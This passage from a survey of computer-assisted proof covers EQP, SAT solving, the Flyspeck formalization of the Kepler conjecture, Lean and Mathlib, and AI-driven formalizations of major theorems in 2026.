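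Even one match can have many solutions, because terms joined by + can be regrouped in any way. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, counts 1,044,569 ways to match *x* + *x* + *x* with *y* + *z* + *u* + *v*. One of EQP's shortcuts reduced these to 139, at the risk of missing a proof. The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. According to Dean and Naibo, it followed several weeks of failed runs with other settings, attempted about 2.6 million rewriting steps and generated 49,548 equations. The final derivation has 13 lines.

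EQP could not write out its proof in enough detail for a mechanical check. McCune therefore used its output to guide another prover, Otter, to a fully detailed proof, which a very simple third program then checked. Winker's results went through the same procedure.

The *New York Times* reported that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* rejected the newspaper's claim that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy. It also noted that the theorem had a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones.

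A more important reason why the method did not spread is that the problem suited the program unusually well. EQP could handle only equations, and the Robbins problem consists of three short ones. Winker had also reduced it to a question that a search could settle. A typical theorem in geometry or number theory depends on many definitions and earlier results, each of which adds possible next steps to the search. EQP also made no use of what its equations meant, so its success gave mathematicians in other fields little to build on. Researchers did use the approach again on similar problems, including a conjecture in non-commutative algebra that Michael Kinyon, Robert Veroff and Petr Vojtěchovský worked on.

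### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Another kind of search, SAT solving, had more success by working on finite problems. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. If there are none, it can produce a proof of that.

Pythagorean triples are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>. Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored this way, but no such coloring exists once 7,825 is included.

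To turn the question into a formula, let *x*<sub>3</sub> be true if 3 is red and false if it is blue, and do the same for every other number. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions, called *clauses*:

(*x*<sub>3</sub> or *x*<sub>4</sub> or *x*<sub>5</sub>) and (not *x*<sub>3</sub> or not *x*<sub>4</sub> or not *x*<sub>5</sub>).

The first excludes three blues and the second excludes three reds. All the triples up to 7,825 give 18,944 clauses in 6,494 variables. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be ignored, because the number can always be colored last. Repeating this step leaves 3,745 variables. The colors are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues also colored 2,520 red, choosing it because it appears in the most remaining triples.

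There are still more than 10<sup>1100</sup> colorings, far too many to try. A solver avoids trying most of them by working out what each choice forces. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, which may force the colors of other numbers. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver records a new clause that rules out every coloring with the same choices. Heule and colleagues first split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colors of 12 to 49 well-chosen numbers in each, then split the cases further and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. Heule had adjusted the splitting rules by hand for this problem, which cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000.

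Why the coloring fails at 7,825 is easy to state. Once 2,520 is colored red, every valid coloring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But only the computer search shows that those four colors are forced.

### Checking 200 terabytes

A computer can check the coloring for 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, which *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (Norman, 2016) compares to all the digitized text held by the US Library of Congress.

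A separate program checks this proof without repeating the search. Each line of the proof adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. Deleting a clause cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable, and the checker runs a short test on each added clause that guarantees the same. The proof ends by adding an empty clause, which no values can satisfy, so the original formula must have been unsolvable too. A further check confirms that the million cases cover every possibility.

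Checking the proof took about 16,000 processor hours. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof, which takes another 13,000 hours. The program that translates the question into clauses has only 19 lines, so a person can check that the formula expresses the right problem. They described the proof as "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader and left open whether a readable one exists. SAT solvers have since settled other finite problems, such as how many points in a plane guarantee a convex hexagon with no other point inside.

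### Why general provers stalled

In 1974 Michael Rabin argued that general proof search is inherently difficult. He and Michael Fischer had studied statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can determine whether any such statement is true, but they proved that every algorithm needs more than 2<sup>2<sup>*cn*</sup></sup> steps for some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. Dean and Naibo use results of this kind to argue that finding proofs will remain hard for computers. In 2024 they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had settled.

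The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, has since provided one. Rabin's result still holds, but it concerns the hardest statements of each length, and the theorems mathematicians care about may be much easier. Similarly, every known method of SAT solving takes exponential time in the worst case, yet solvers often handle very large formulas. General provers needed a better way to choose their next step, and for decades they had little beyond broad rules of thumb. Provers based on language models later learned to make this choice from examples.

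Petkovšek and colleagues quote David Bressoud's remark that the all-purpose proof machine might be dead but "tightly targeted machines are thriving". One practical advantage of a targeted machine is that people can often tell beforehand whether a problem suits it. Someone with a sum of binomial coefficients knows which program to try and usually gets an answer quickly. When a general prover runs for a long time without a result, people learn very little from that. A week into EQP's run, which eventually succeeded, McCune had no way to tell how much longer it would need.

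## The Kepler conjecture and the Flyspeck project

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement, the face-centered cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74.05 percent. Johannes Kepler proposed the conjecture in 1611, and Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Their proof combined a long written argument with many different programs, unlike the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, which one program could check because all its lines had the same simple form. Twelve referees gave up trying to check all of Hales and Ferguson's proof. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, which completed a formal proof in 2014.

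### From infinitely many balls to a finite problem

A packing of all space contains infinitely many balls, so describing one takes infinitely many variables. The problem would be finite if each ball could be treated separately, by proving that it fills at most 74.05 percent of its cell, the region of points closer to its center than to any other center. The same approach works for circles in the plane, but it fails in space because twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills about 75.5 percent of it. A proof must therefore show that neighboring cells always make up for the excess.

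In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging over neighboring cells, which would reduce the problem to a finite number of variables, and in 1964 he suggested that computers might handle the calculation. Hales (1998), in *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture*, wrote that the problem had nearly 150 variables and that most researchers thought rigorous methods hopeless for a general problem of that size. Hales and Ferguson made the problem manageable in four steps.

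1. They divided space into a region around each ball and gave each region a score. They designed the score so that a limit on it for any single region implied the limit on density for the whole packing.
2. They represented the balls near a central ball as a graph drawn on a sphere, with a dot for each ball and a line between dots whose balls are close together. Any counterexample to the conjecture had to produce a *tame* graph, one that meets a long list of conditions. A program listed 5,128 candidates.
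3. For each graph, they supposed that a counterexample had that pattern and wrote down inequalities its distances and angles would have to satisfy. They replaced the nonlinear inequalities with weaker linear ones, and used linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to show that these had no solution. This took about 100,000 linear programs.
4. They used a computer to prove about a thousand nonlinear inequalities on which the other steps relied.

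*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates step 3 with a small example. Suppose a counterexample needs a number *x* with *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 2. We replace *x*<sup>2</sup> with a new variable *y* and, instead of requiring *y* = *x*<sup>2</sup>, require only that *y* ≥ 4. Then *x* + *y* must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible, so no such counterexample exists.

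Step 4 used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. For example, π lies between 3.14 and 3.15 and √2 between 1.41 and 1.42, so their sum lies between 4.55 and 4.57. Rounding errors cannot produce a false inequality, provided the program always rounds outward.

The ranges can still be too wide to be useful. When *x* is between 1 and 2, simple subtraction puts *x* − arctan *x* between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not settle whether it is always positive. The subtraction does not account for *x* being the same number in both places. A better method starts from the value at the midpoint, about 0.517, and uses derivatives to show that the function cannot move more than 0.409 away from it. The function therefore lies between 0.108 and 0.927, so it is positive. When this method also fails, the program cuts the range into smaller pieces and tries each one.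 The inequalities in the Kepler proof have up to six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron, so the number of pieces can become very large.

### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, invited Hales to submit the proof. It had reason to be careful, because in 1993 another journal had published Wu-Yi Hsiang's 93-page proof of the conjecture within about a year of receiving it, and other mathematicians, including Hales, then found serious gaps.

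*Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports a talk by Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, about the review of Hales's proof. Hales had submitted 250 pages of argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. A panel of twelve experts started work in 1999. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not completely certify it. "We failed," MacPherson said. Everything the referees checked was as Hales had described, but there was too much to check.

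The programs were especially hard to check. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines of code and Ferguson 137,000, although much of Ferguson's was duplicated. The 1997 proof of the four color theorem had needed fewer than 3,000. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), the referees gave only "a passing glance" to the program that listed the graphs, and some calculations were difficult to find in the code without the authors' help. Hales and Ferguson had written separate programs for the nonlinear inequalities and compared the results, which gave some protection against bugs.

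The *Annals of Mathematics* decided to separate the written argument from the computation. It published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof in six papers in 2006, according to Jeffrey Lagarias, the editor of *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011). The *Annals* also adopted a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on its *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of the proof in the usual way. They may not check the code line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors, such as using interval arithmetic or repeating calculations. Thomas compares this to how scientific journals treat experiments.

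### Why Hales began Flyspeck

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, while the proof was still under review. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), he explains that he was frustrated by the delay and wanted to bypass the referees, though he also expected formal proof to become important to mathematics. The name comes from the initials FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler".

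In 2009 Hales and colleagues estimated that the project would take about twenty work-years and was half finished. Hales later gave the same figure for the completed project. Both figures are estimates, so they are weak evidence that such work can be forecast precisely, but the project clearly did not take much more labor than the team expected. Twenty work-years was still an enormous amount of labor for checking one theorem, and few mathematicians would have done that much work to avoid ordinary peer review.

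The work was easy to divide. Once the team had fixed the definitions and the statement of a lemma, anyone could prove it, because the proof assistant checked the result. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work, and their proof scripts came to about half a million lines.

### How the team verified each part

Flyspeck used two proof assistants, Isabelle for the list of graphs and HOL Light for everything else. HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms.

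| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Hales rewrote the written part of the proof instead of formalizing it as it stood. His first attempt to fill in the details grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. He later adopted a simpler way to divide space that Christian Marchal found in 2007, which shortened the text but required more computation. For most of the project, Hales thought he would finish sooner by improving the mathematics than by formalizing what he already had.

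The new version depends on an inequality that is simple to state. In a packing of balls of radius 1 with one ball centered at the origin, every other center at a distance *t* between 2 and 2.52 from the origin gets the weight (2.52 − *t*)/0.52, which is 1 if the ball touches the central one and falls to 0 at 2.52. The inequality is that these weights add up to at most 12. Twelve balls touching the central one, as in the orange stack, reach this limit. Proving the inequality still requires the graphs and linear programs.

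Formalizing the text was slow partly because authors had to find earlier theorems before they could cite them by name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

For the graphs, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program in Isabelle's logic and proved that it could not miss a tame graph. It could keep some graphs that were not tame, but each of these only added a case to rule out later. Isabelle then ran the program and found at most 2,771 different graphs under the original definition of tameness. The list of 5,128 was longer because it contained duplicates and some graphs that were not tame. Marchal's approach changed the definition, which increased the list to 18,762 graphs and required the program to examine about two billion along the way.

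As with Wilf and Zeilberger's identities, each linear program came with a certificate that is easy to check. Suppose a case requires *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6 and *x* ≥ 5. A program outside HOL Light finds that multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the *y* terms. This leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 5, which contradicts the third inequality. HOL Light only has to check the multiplication and addition. Alexey Solovyev completed this part, which had 43,078 linear programs after the team split difficult cases.

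Solovyev also verified the nonlinear inequalities, which everyone had expected to be the hardest part. HOL Light does arithmetic by applying rules of logic, so it calculates far more slowly than ordinary software. He used an ordinary program to find how to divide up each range, so that HOL Light had to check only the divisions that worked. Even so, the check took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014, compared with about ten hours for Hales's informal version. A repeat of the check at Radboud University that October gave identical results.

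*Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) reports that the team finished in 2014 and that the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the official account in 2017. An anonymous referee also reran every part of the verification.

### What errors Flyspeck found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors and filled one significant gap. In one step of the original proof, Hales slid groups of balls around until the regions between them had simple polygons as boundaries. He had not considered that another ball might block the movement. In 2009 Hales and colleagues proved that this never happens, in an argument more than ten pages long. People found the gap while writing out the proof in enough detail to formalize it, before any proof assistant had checked that part.

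Nipkow's work also exposed a bug in the Java program. The 1998 proof never ran the faulty code, so its list of graphs was complete, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof.

The referees had therefore been right about the theorem, even though they missed a gap in its proof. Their 99 percent certainty was a reasonable judgment of whether the approach worked, but a less reliable guide to whether the proof included every step. Hales and colleagues note that Flyspeck does not show the original proof to be free of errors, because the team formalized a different version.

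### What people still had to trust

The referees had to judge whether a long argument and a large collection of programs worked together. After Flyspeck, a skeptic could focus on the formal statement, the kernels and the places where the team had joined separate pieces of the proof.

The formal statement says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of centers within distance *r* of the origin is at most

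π*r*<sup>3</sup>/√18 + *cr*<sup>2</sup>.

A container of radius *r* has *r*<sup>3</sup> times the volume of one ball, so the first term is the number of balls it would hold at Kepler's density. The second term allows for balls at the edge and shrinks relative to the first as *r* grows. The team chose this form so that readers would not have to check a formal definition of volume.

To check HOL Light, Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in another system, HOL Zero. He also advised auditors to assume malicious intent, because someone trying to finish on time might exploit a flaw in the software. This kind of audit needs people trained to use proof assistants, but very little of it needs an expert on sphere packing.

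Hales told *New Scientist* that the referees' opinion about the proof's correctness "no longer matters". *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014), a philosopher's reply, agreed that computers could relieve people of tedious checking but expressed reservations about the larger claim. Hales was largely right about correctness, but referees also judge whether a result is important and whether readers can understand it. Flyspeck left those judgments to people.

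Combining the pieces of the proof needed the most care. HOL Light had checked the nonlinear inequalities in many separate sessions, and the team combined the results using a modified version that accepted a result from another session only if all the underlying definitions and axioms matched. Hales translated the statement of the theorem about the graphs from Isabelle to HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof uses the translated statement as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced another, partly automatic translation, but someone still had to check that it agreed with Hales's.

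## Proof assistants and shared libraries of formal proofs

The Flyspeck team had to translate a theorem by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light because each proof assistant has its own language and its own library of proved theorems. If a project needs a theorem that its library lacks, somebody has to prove it there first. For decades this made formal proof so laborious that few people outside a small group of specialists attempted it. A large shared library for Lean reduced the work, and in 2026 AI systems reduced it much further.

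### From Automath to Lean

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in 1967. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the compiler rejects a program that puts a name where a number belongs. Automath treats each mathematical statement as a type and each proof as a value of that type, so it checks a proof by checking types. The proof assistants Coq and Lean still work this way.

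*Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) dates the start of Mizar to a 1973 presentation by Andrzej Trybulec. Mizar uses set theory, the foundation most mathematicians learn. Isabelle followed in 1986 and Coq in 1989, and John Harrison developed HOL Light in the 1990s. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Slides from the Topos Institute (2021) describe the volunteers who maintained Lean 3 and Mathlib as mainly mathematicians and computer scientists, most of them young.

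*What in the Name of Euclid Is Going On Here?*, an article in *Science*, explains that computer scientists worked on proof assistants for more than 30 years because they wanted programs that could be proved free of bugs. The claim that a program does its job correctly is a kind of theorem. Mathematicians had not asked for most of these systems.

### The cost of a formal proof

The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof. In *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report turning about 250 pages of mathematics, which prove a famous result about finite groups, into about 40,000 lines of formal proof. If a page has 35 lines, the ordinary proof has 8,750 lines and the factor is about 4.6.

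That figure leaves out most of the work. The whole project came to more than 150,000 lines, and almost 80 percent of them covered background that the 250 pages assumed. *blow-up factor*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, also names missing libraries as a reason formalization takes so long.

Formal proof was just as slow in software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*). A mathematician who considered formalizing a paper therefore faced months or years of extra work. Journal editors didn't ask for it, and the author gained little if experts already accepted the theorem.

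### The odd order theorem

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The odd order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is *solvable*, which means it breaks down into the simplest possible pieces, groups that cycle through a prime number of positions. Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof filled an entire journal issue in 1963.

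After formalizing the four color theorem, Gonthier led the formalization of the odd order theorem in Coq. It took six years, ended in September 2012, and has 15 authors. The proof contains no long computer calculations. It was hard to formalize because it combines several subjects, including group theory, linear algebra and Galois theory, and mathematicians switch between them without comment.

Much of the team's work consisted of deciding how to represent familiar objects. A textbook moves freely between a group, its subgroups and their subgroups. Giving each of these its own type in Coq would have required explicit translations between them, so the team treated the groups in an argument as subsets of one larger group with a single operation, and created a new type only when they had to. Gonthier and colleagues report that getting the libraries right took more time than anything else. They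 corrected or rephrased a few arguments in their source books, but the theorem had already been accepted for almost fifty years, and the library was the most useful product of the project.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment on December 5, 2020, because he was not completely sure of one of his own proofs. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis on more algebraic foundations, and their theory depended on a theorem whose proof few people were likely to check in detail. Johan Commelin led the formalization in Lean. Working from a written plan of the argument, the team divided up the lemmas, as the Flyspeck team had. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) names about twenty contributors and gives July 14, 2022 as the completion date.

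By the end of May 2021, Lean had checked the part of Scholze's proof that worried him most. He said then that the work had also taught him why the proof succeeded. He had not previously understood why the argument needed to switch at one point from the real numbers to series with whole-number coefficients.

The reason involves *convex* shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The theory measures size in a way that produces shapes that are not convex. One example is the set of points (*x*, *y*) for which √|*x*| + √|*y*| is at most 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the shape, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), gives a sum of about 1.41, so it lies outside. While the team was formalizing a lemma about convex geometry, Scholze realized that his strange step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

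Critics of the four color proof had complained that a computer check brings no understanding. Here a formalization did bring some, but it came from people working through the details, not from the kernel's check. If an AI system formalizes a paper overnight, the paper's author may learn whether the proof is correct without understanding it any better.

### The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, partly to find out how a large group could do mathematics together online. The project studied *magmas* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*). A magma is a set with an operation, written ∘, that combines any two elements into a single element of the set. Participants took the 4,694 simplest equations that such an operation might satisfy and set out to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs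 of different equations, whether the first implies the second.

Some implications are easy to prove. If *x* = *y* ∘ *z* holds for all *x*, *y* and *z*, then all elements are equal, so the magma has only one element and satisfies every other equation too. To show that one equation does not imply another, it is enough to find a magma that satisfies only the first. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law. If *x* ∘ *y* is the average of *x* and *y*, the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, but (0 ∘ 4) ∘ 8 is 5, while 0 ∘ (4 ∘ 8) is 3.

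Earlier online collaborations, called Polymath projects, relied on human moderators to review contributions. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao had seen this reliance as perhaps the biggest challenge of such projects. Moderators could not have reviewed 22 million answers, so contributors submitted proofs in Lean. Lean checked the proofs automatically, so contributors did not need to know one another or trust one another's competence.

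Programs did most of the proving. About 8.2 million of the implications were true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. Most of the rest followed by chaining, since if *A* implies *B* and *B* implies *C*, then *A* implies *C*. People chose the question, devised ways to build counterexamples and worked on about two dozen cases that the standard methods could not settle. The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

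The project reached its main goal on April 14, 2025, after about seven months, and its paper has 34 authors. The organizers had picked a problem that divides into millions of independent questions. Few research problems divide this way, but long proofs do divide into lemmas. The AI projects of 2026 used the same arrangement, with software agents in place of volunteers.

### How people build and review Mathlib

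Mathlib began in 2017 and had 1.9 million lines of code by August 2025 (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025). Mizar's library was larger, at 3.7 million lines, as was Isabelle's main archive, at 4.8 million. About half of the articles in Isabelle's archive concern algorithms. Mathlib's advantage is that its contributors maintain it as a single connected library, so theorems about groups and theorems about geometry use the same definition of a group.

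Anyone can propose an addition to the library. Software compiles it and confirms that the proofs have no gaps or extra axioms, and programs called *linters* flag common problems such as unused assumptions. Anyone can then comment, and experienced reviewers can recommend the addition, but one of about 30 maintainers has to approve it. Baanen and colleagues compare this arrangement to referees and editors at a journal. Most maintainers have other jobs, and about 1,500 proposals were open in August 2025.

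Since Lean has already checked the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on definitions and organization. A definition is not true or false, so Lean's proof checker cannot reject one for being a poor choice. For example, natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when subtracting them. This is a reasonable convention, but it makes (2 − 3) + 3 equal 3 instead of 2, and an author who forgets it may state the wrong theorem.

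A definition can also be correct but awkward to use. Mathlib used to define combined structures such as "ordered group" and "ordered monoid", which each join an algebraic structure to an ordering. Ten kinds of each could give a hundred combinations, which Lean would have to search through whenever it needed a basic fact. Maintainers later separated algebra from ordering to avoid this growth. Both designs are logically sound, and it took experience with a large library to see which worked better.

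Libraries also need constant maintenance. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, volunteers spent ten months converting about a million lines. Mathlib changes so often that code written for one version may not compile with the next, so a formal proof that nobody maintains gradually becomes unusable for new work.

Many definitions are still missing. For Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, Kevin Buzzard's team wrote Lean statements, without proofs, of 50 theorems that the *Annals of Mathematics* had published since 2020. Even stating the theorems required many new definitions.

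### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In 2024 Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a multi-year community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude formalized it first, between August 7 and August 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that dozens of Claude agents produced about six billion tokens (words and word fragments).

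Early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of how statements depend on one another, so an agent can choose one, prove it and make it available to the others. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

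The agents overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the proof of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

Lean and two independent programs checked the result. One of the two programs also confirmed that the final statement matched the version already in Mathlib, so readers did not have to study the 13 million lines to know which theorem Claude had proved. The agents followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof, relied on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one.

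### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The classification theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The odd order theorem is one of its early steps.

A team based mainly at Tsinghua University had started formalizing this proof in January 2026. Han (2026) reported on September 3, in *AI写下近百万行代码* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code"), that the team's AI system had formalized the odd order theorem and three later theorems in seven months. Zhou Yuan, one of the researchers, said that a formal proof of the whole classification was still a huge distance away, but the company Axiom released one on October 26.

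Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, nearly as much as Mathlib accumulated in its first eight years. The formalization has about 2,900 lines per page of the original proof, compared with 600 for the odd order theorem including its libraries. The comparison is rough because the two projects needed different background material, but AI agents have little reason to be brief when each line takes so little effort to write.

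Axiom found many misprints and missing assumptions in the published articles, as well as 34 noteworthy problems. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem in a different way. As with the Kepler conjecture, experts were right about the result but missed a fault in the argument.

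The statement of the theorem is much harder to check than Fermat's because it needs definitions of all the groups on the list. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines by Xena's count, and as of November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered Axiom's proof the best evidence that they were right. The proof rules out a definition that leaves a real group off the list, but it doesn't rule out one loose enough to let in extra groups.

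### Mathematicians check their own papers

*Mathematics* (He, 2025), a survey from November 2025, still treated automatically formalizing all journal papers as a possibility for the "not too distant future". Three months later Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, began formalizing research papers with AI. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in late 2025 and probably being its worst student. Within a month of starting to formalize papers, Taylor and Jaume de Dios Pont had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since verified their own papers.

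Taylor uses formal proof during research as well as at the end. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six parts that must all fit together. Once Lean has checked one part, the authors can take more risks with the next.

The mathematician still has to read the statements. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation for this. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for any paper under 150 pages that depends only on itself and Mathlib.

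A dozen enthusiasts using this method does not make it ordinary practice, especially since they work with some of the people who developed it. But anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now avoid most of the effort that kept mathematicians away for decades. Automath appeared nearly sixty years ago, so formal checking is well past the three-year limit for a milestone. Using AI to write formal proofs is newer, and it would qualify if it became routine among mathematicians by early 2029.

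### The dispute over formalizing everything

Some AI enthusiasts now want to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven leading members of the Lean and Mathlib community, support the goal but oppose rushing it. They argue that a formal proof nobody uses has little value, and that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none.

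Their main example is a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize the theorem while a group of mathematicians was still working on it. The group tried to clean up the company's code, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and went back to writing its own version with help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value. Buzzard, one of the seven, had sounded more positive in Anthropic's announcement, saying that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon". The two judgments are compatible, because code can support more code without being easy for other people to reuse. Claude's agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another, but Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. People who want to use one of its intermediate theorems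 may find it easier to formalize the theorem from scratch.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a broader objection, which they first raised with Alan Perlis in 1979. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, which takes scarce attention. Machines that produce unread proofs use up that attention without adding to understanding. The argument applies less to formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof mathematicians have studied for thirty years, than to new theorems that arrive with no readable explanation.

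One argument for formalizing everything is reliability. Axiom's 34 problems show that even a celebrated proof can still contain faults after decades of reading. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales, who led Flyspeck, writes that he values mathematics above all for its reliability "in support of science and civilization". Avigad and colleagues put more weight on new research. They want AI systems to write formal proofs as they work, so that Lean can reject wrong steps immediately. In many fields, this requires definitions and theorems that no library yet contains.

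*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) estimates that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. It calls for new libraries to build on Mathlib without duplicating it, keep up with its new versions, and review additions in public. Tau Ceti, a library that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib are helping to start, attempts this with code written entirely by AI. Other AI systems review the code, while people direct the work. The library contains Axiom's statement of the classification theorem, including the definitions of the sporadic groups that Buzzard was still waiting for someone to check.

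## Language models that prove theorems, 2024 to 2026

The AI agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow. Finding a new proof is a separate task, and in 2024 the best AI provers were still attempting it on high-school competition problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open research problems. Nearly all the results came from one model that received a single prompt per problem.

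### How training and search work

A language model learns to continue text one token at a time. After training on enough mathematics, it can write something that looks like a proof but often isn't one. Developers therefore train it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. If 3 attempts out of 64 pass, the model might manage 10 next time. If none pass, it learns very little from that problem, so developers need problems at many levels of difficulty.

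Developers can also run many attempts in parallel once training is over. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, 5,000 attempts will include at least one correct proof more than 99 percent of the time. Developers must then find the correct proofs among the failures. On average, 5,000 attempts produce five good proofs, and a checker that wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred would pass about 50 bad ones with them. The kernel of a proof assistant almost never accepts a bad proof, so developers can search through far more attempts with it than with a less reliable checker.

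AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses Lean to check its proofs. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Mistranslated problems were still useful practice, since Lean could check proofs of those statements too. For each hard competition problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those as well.

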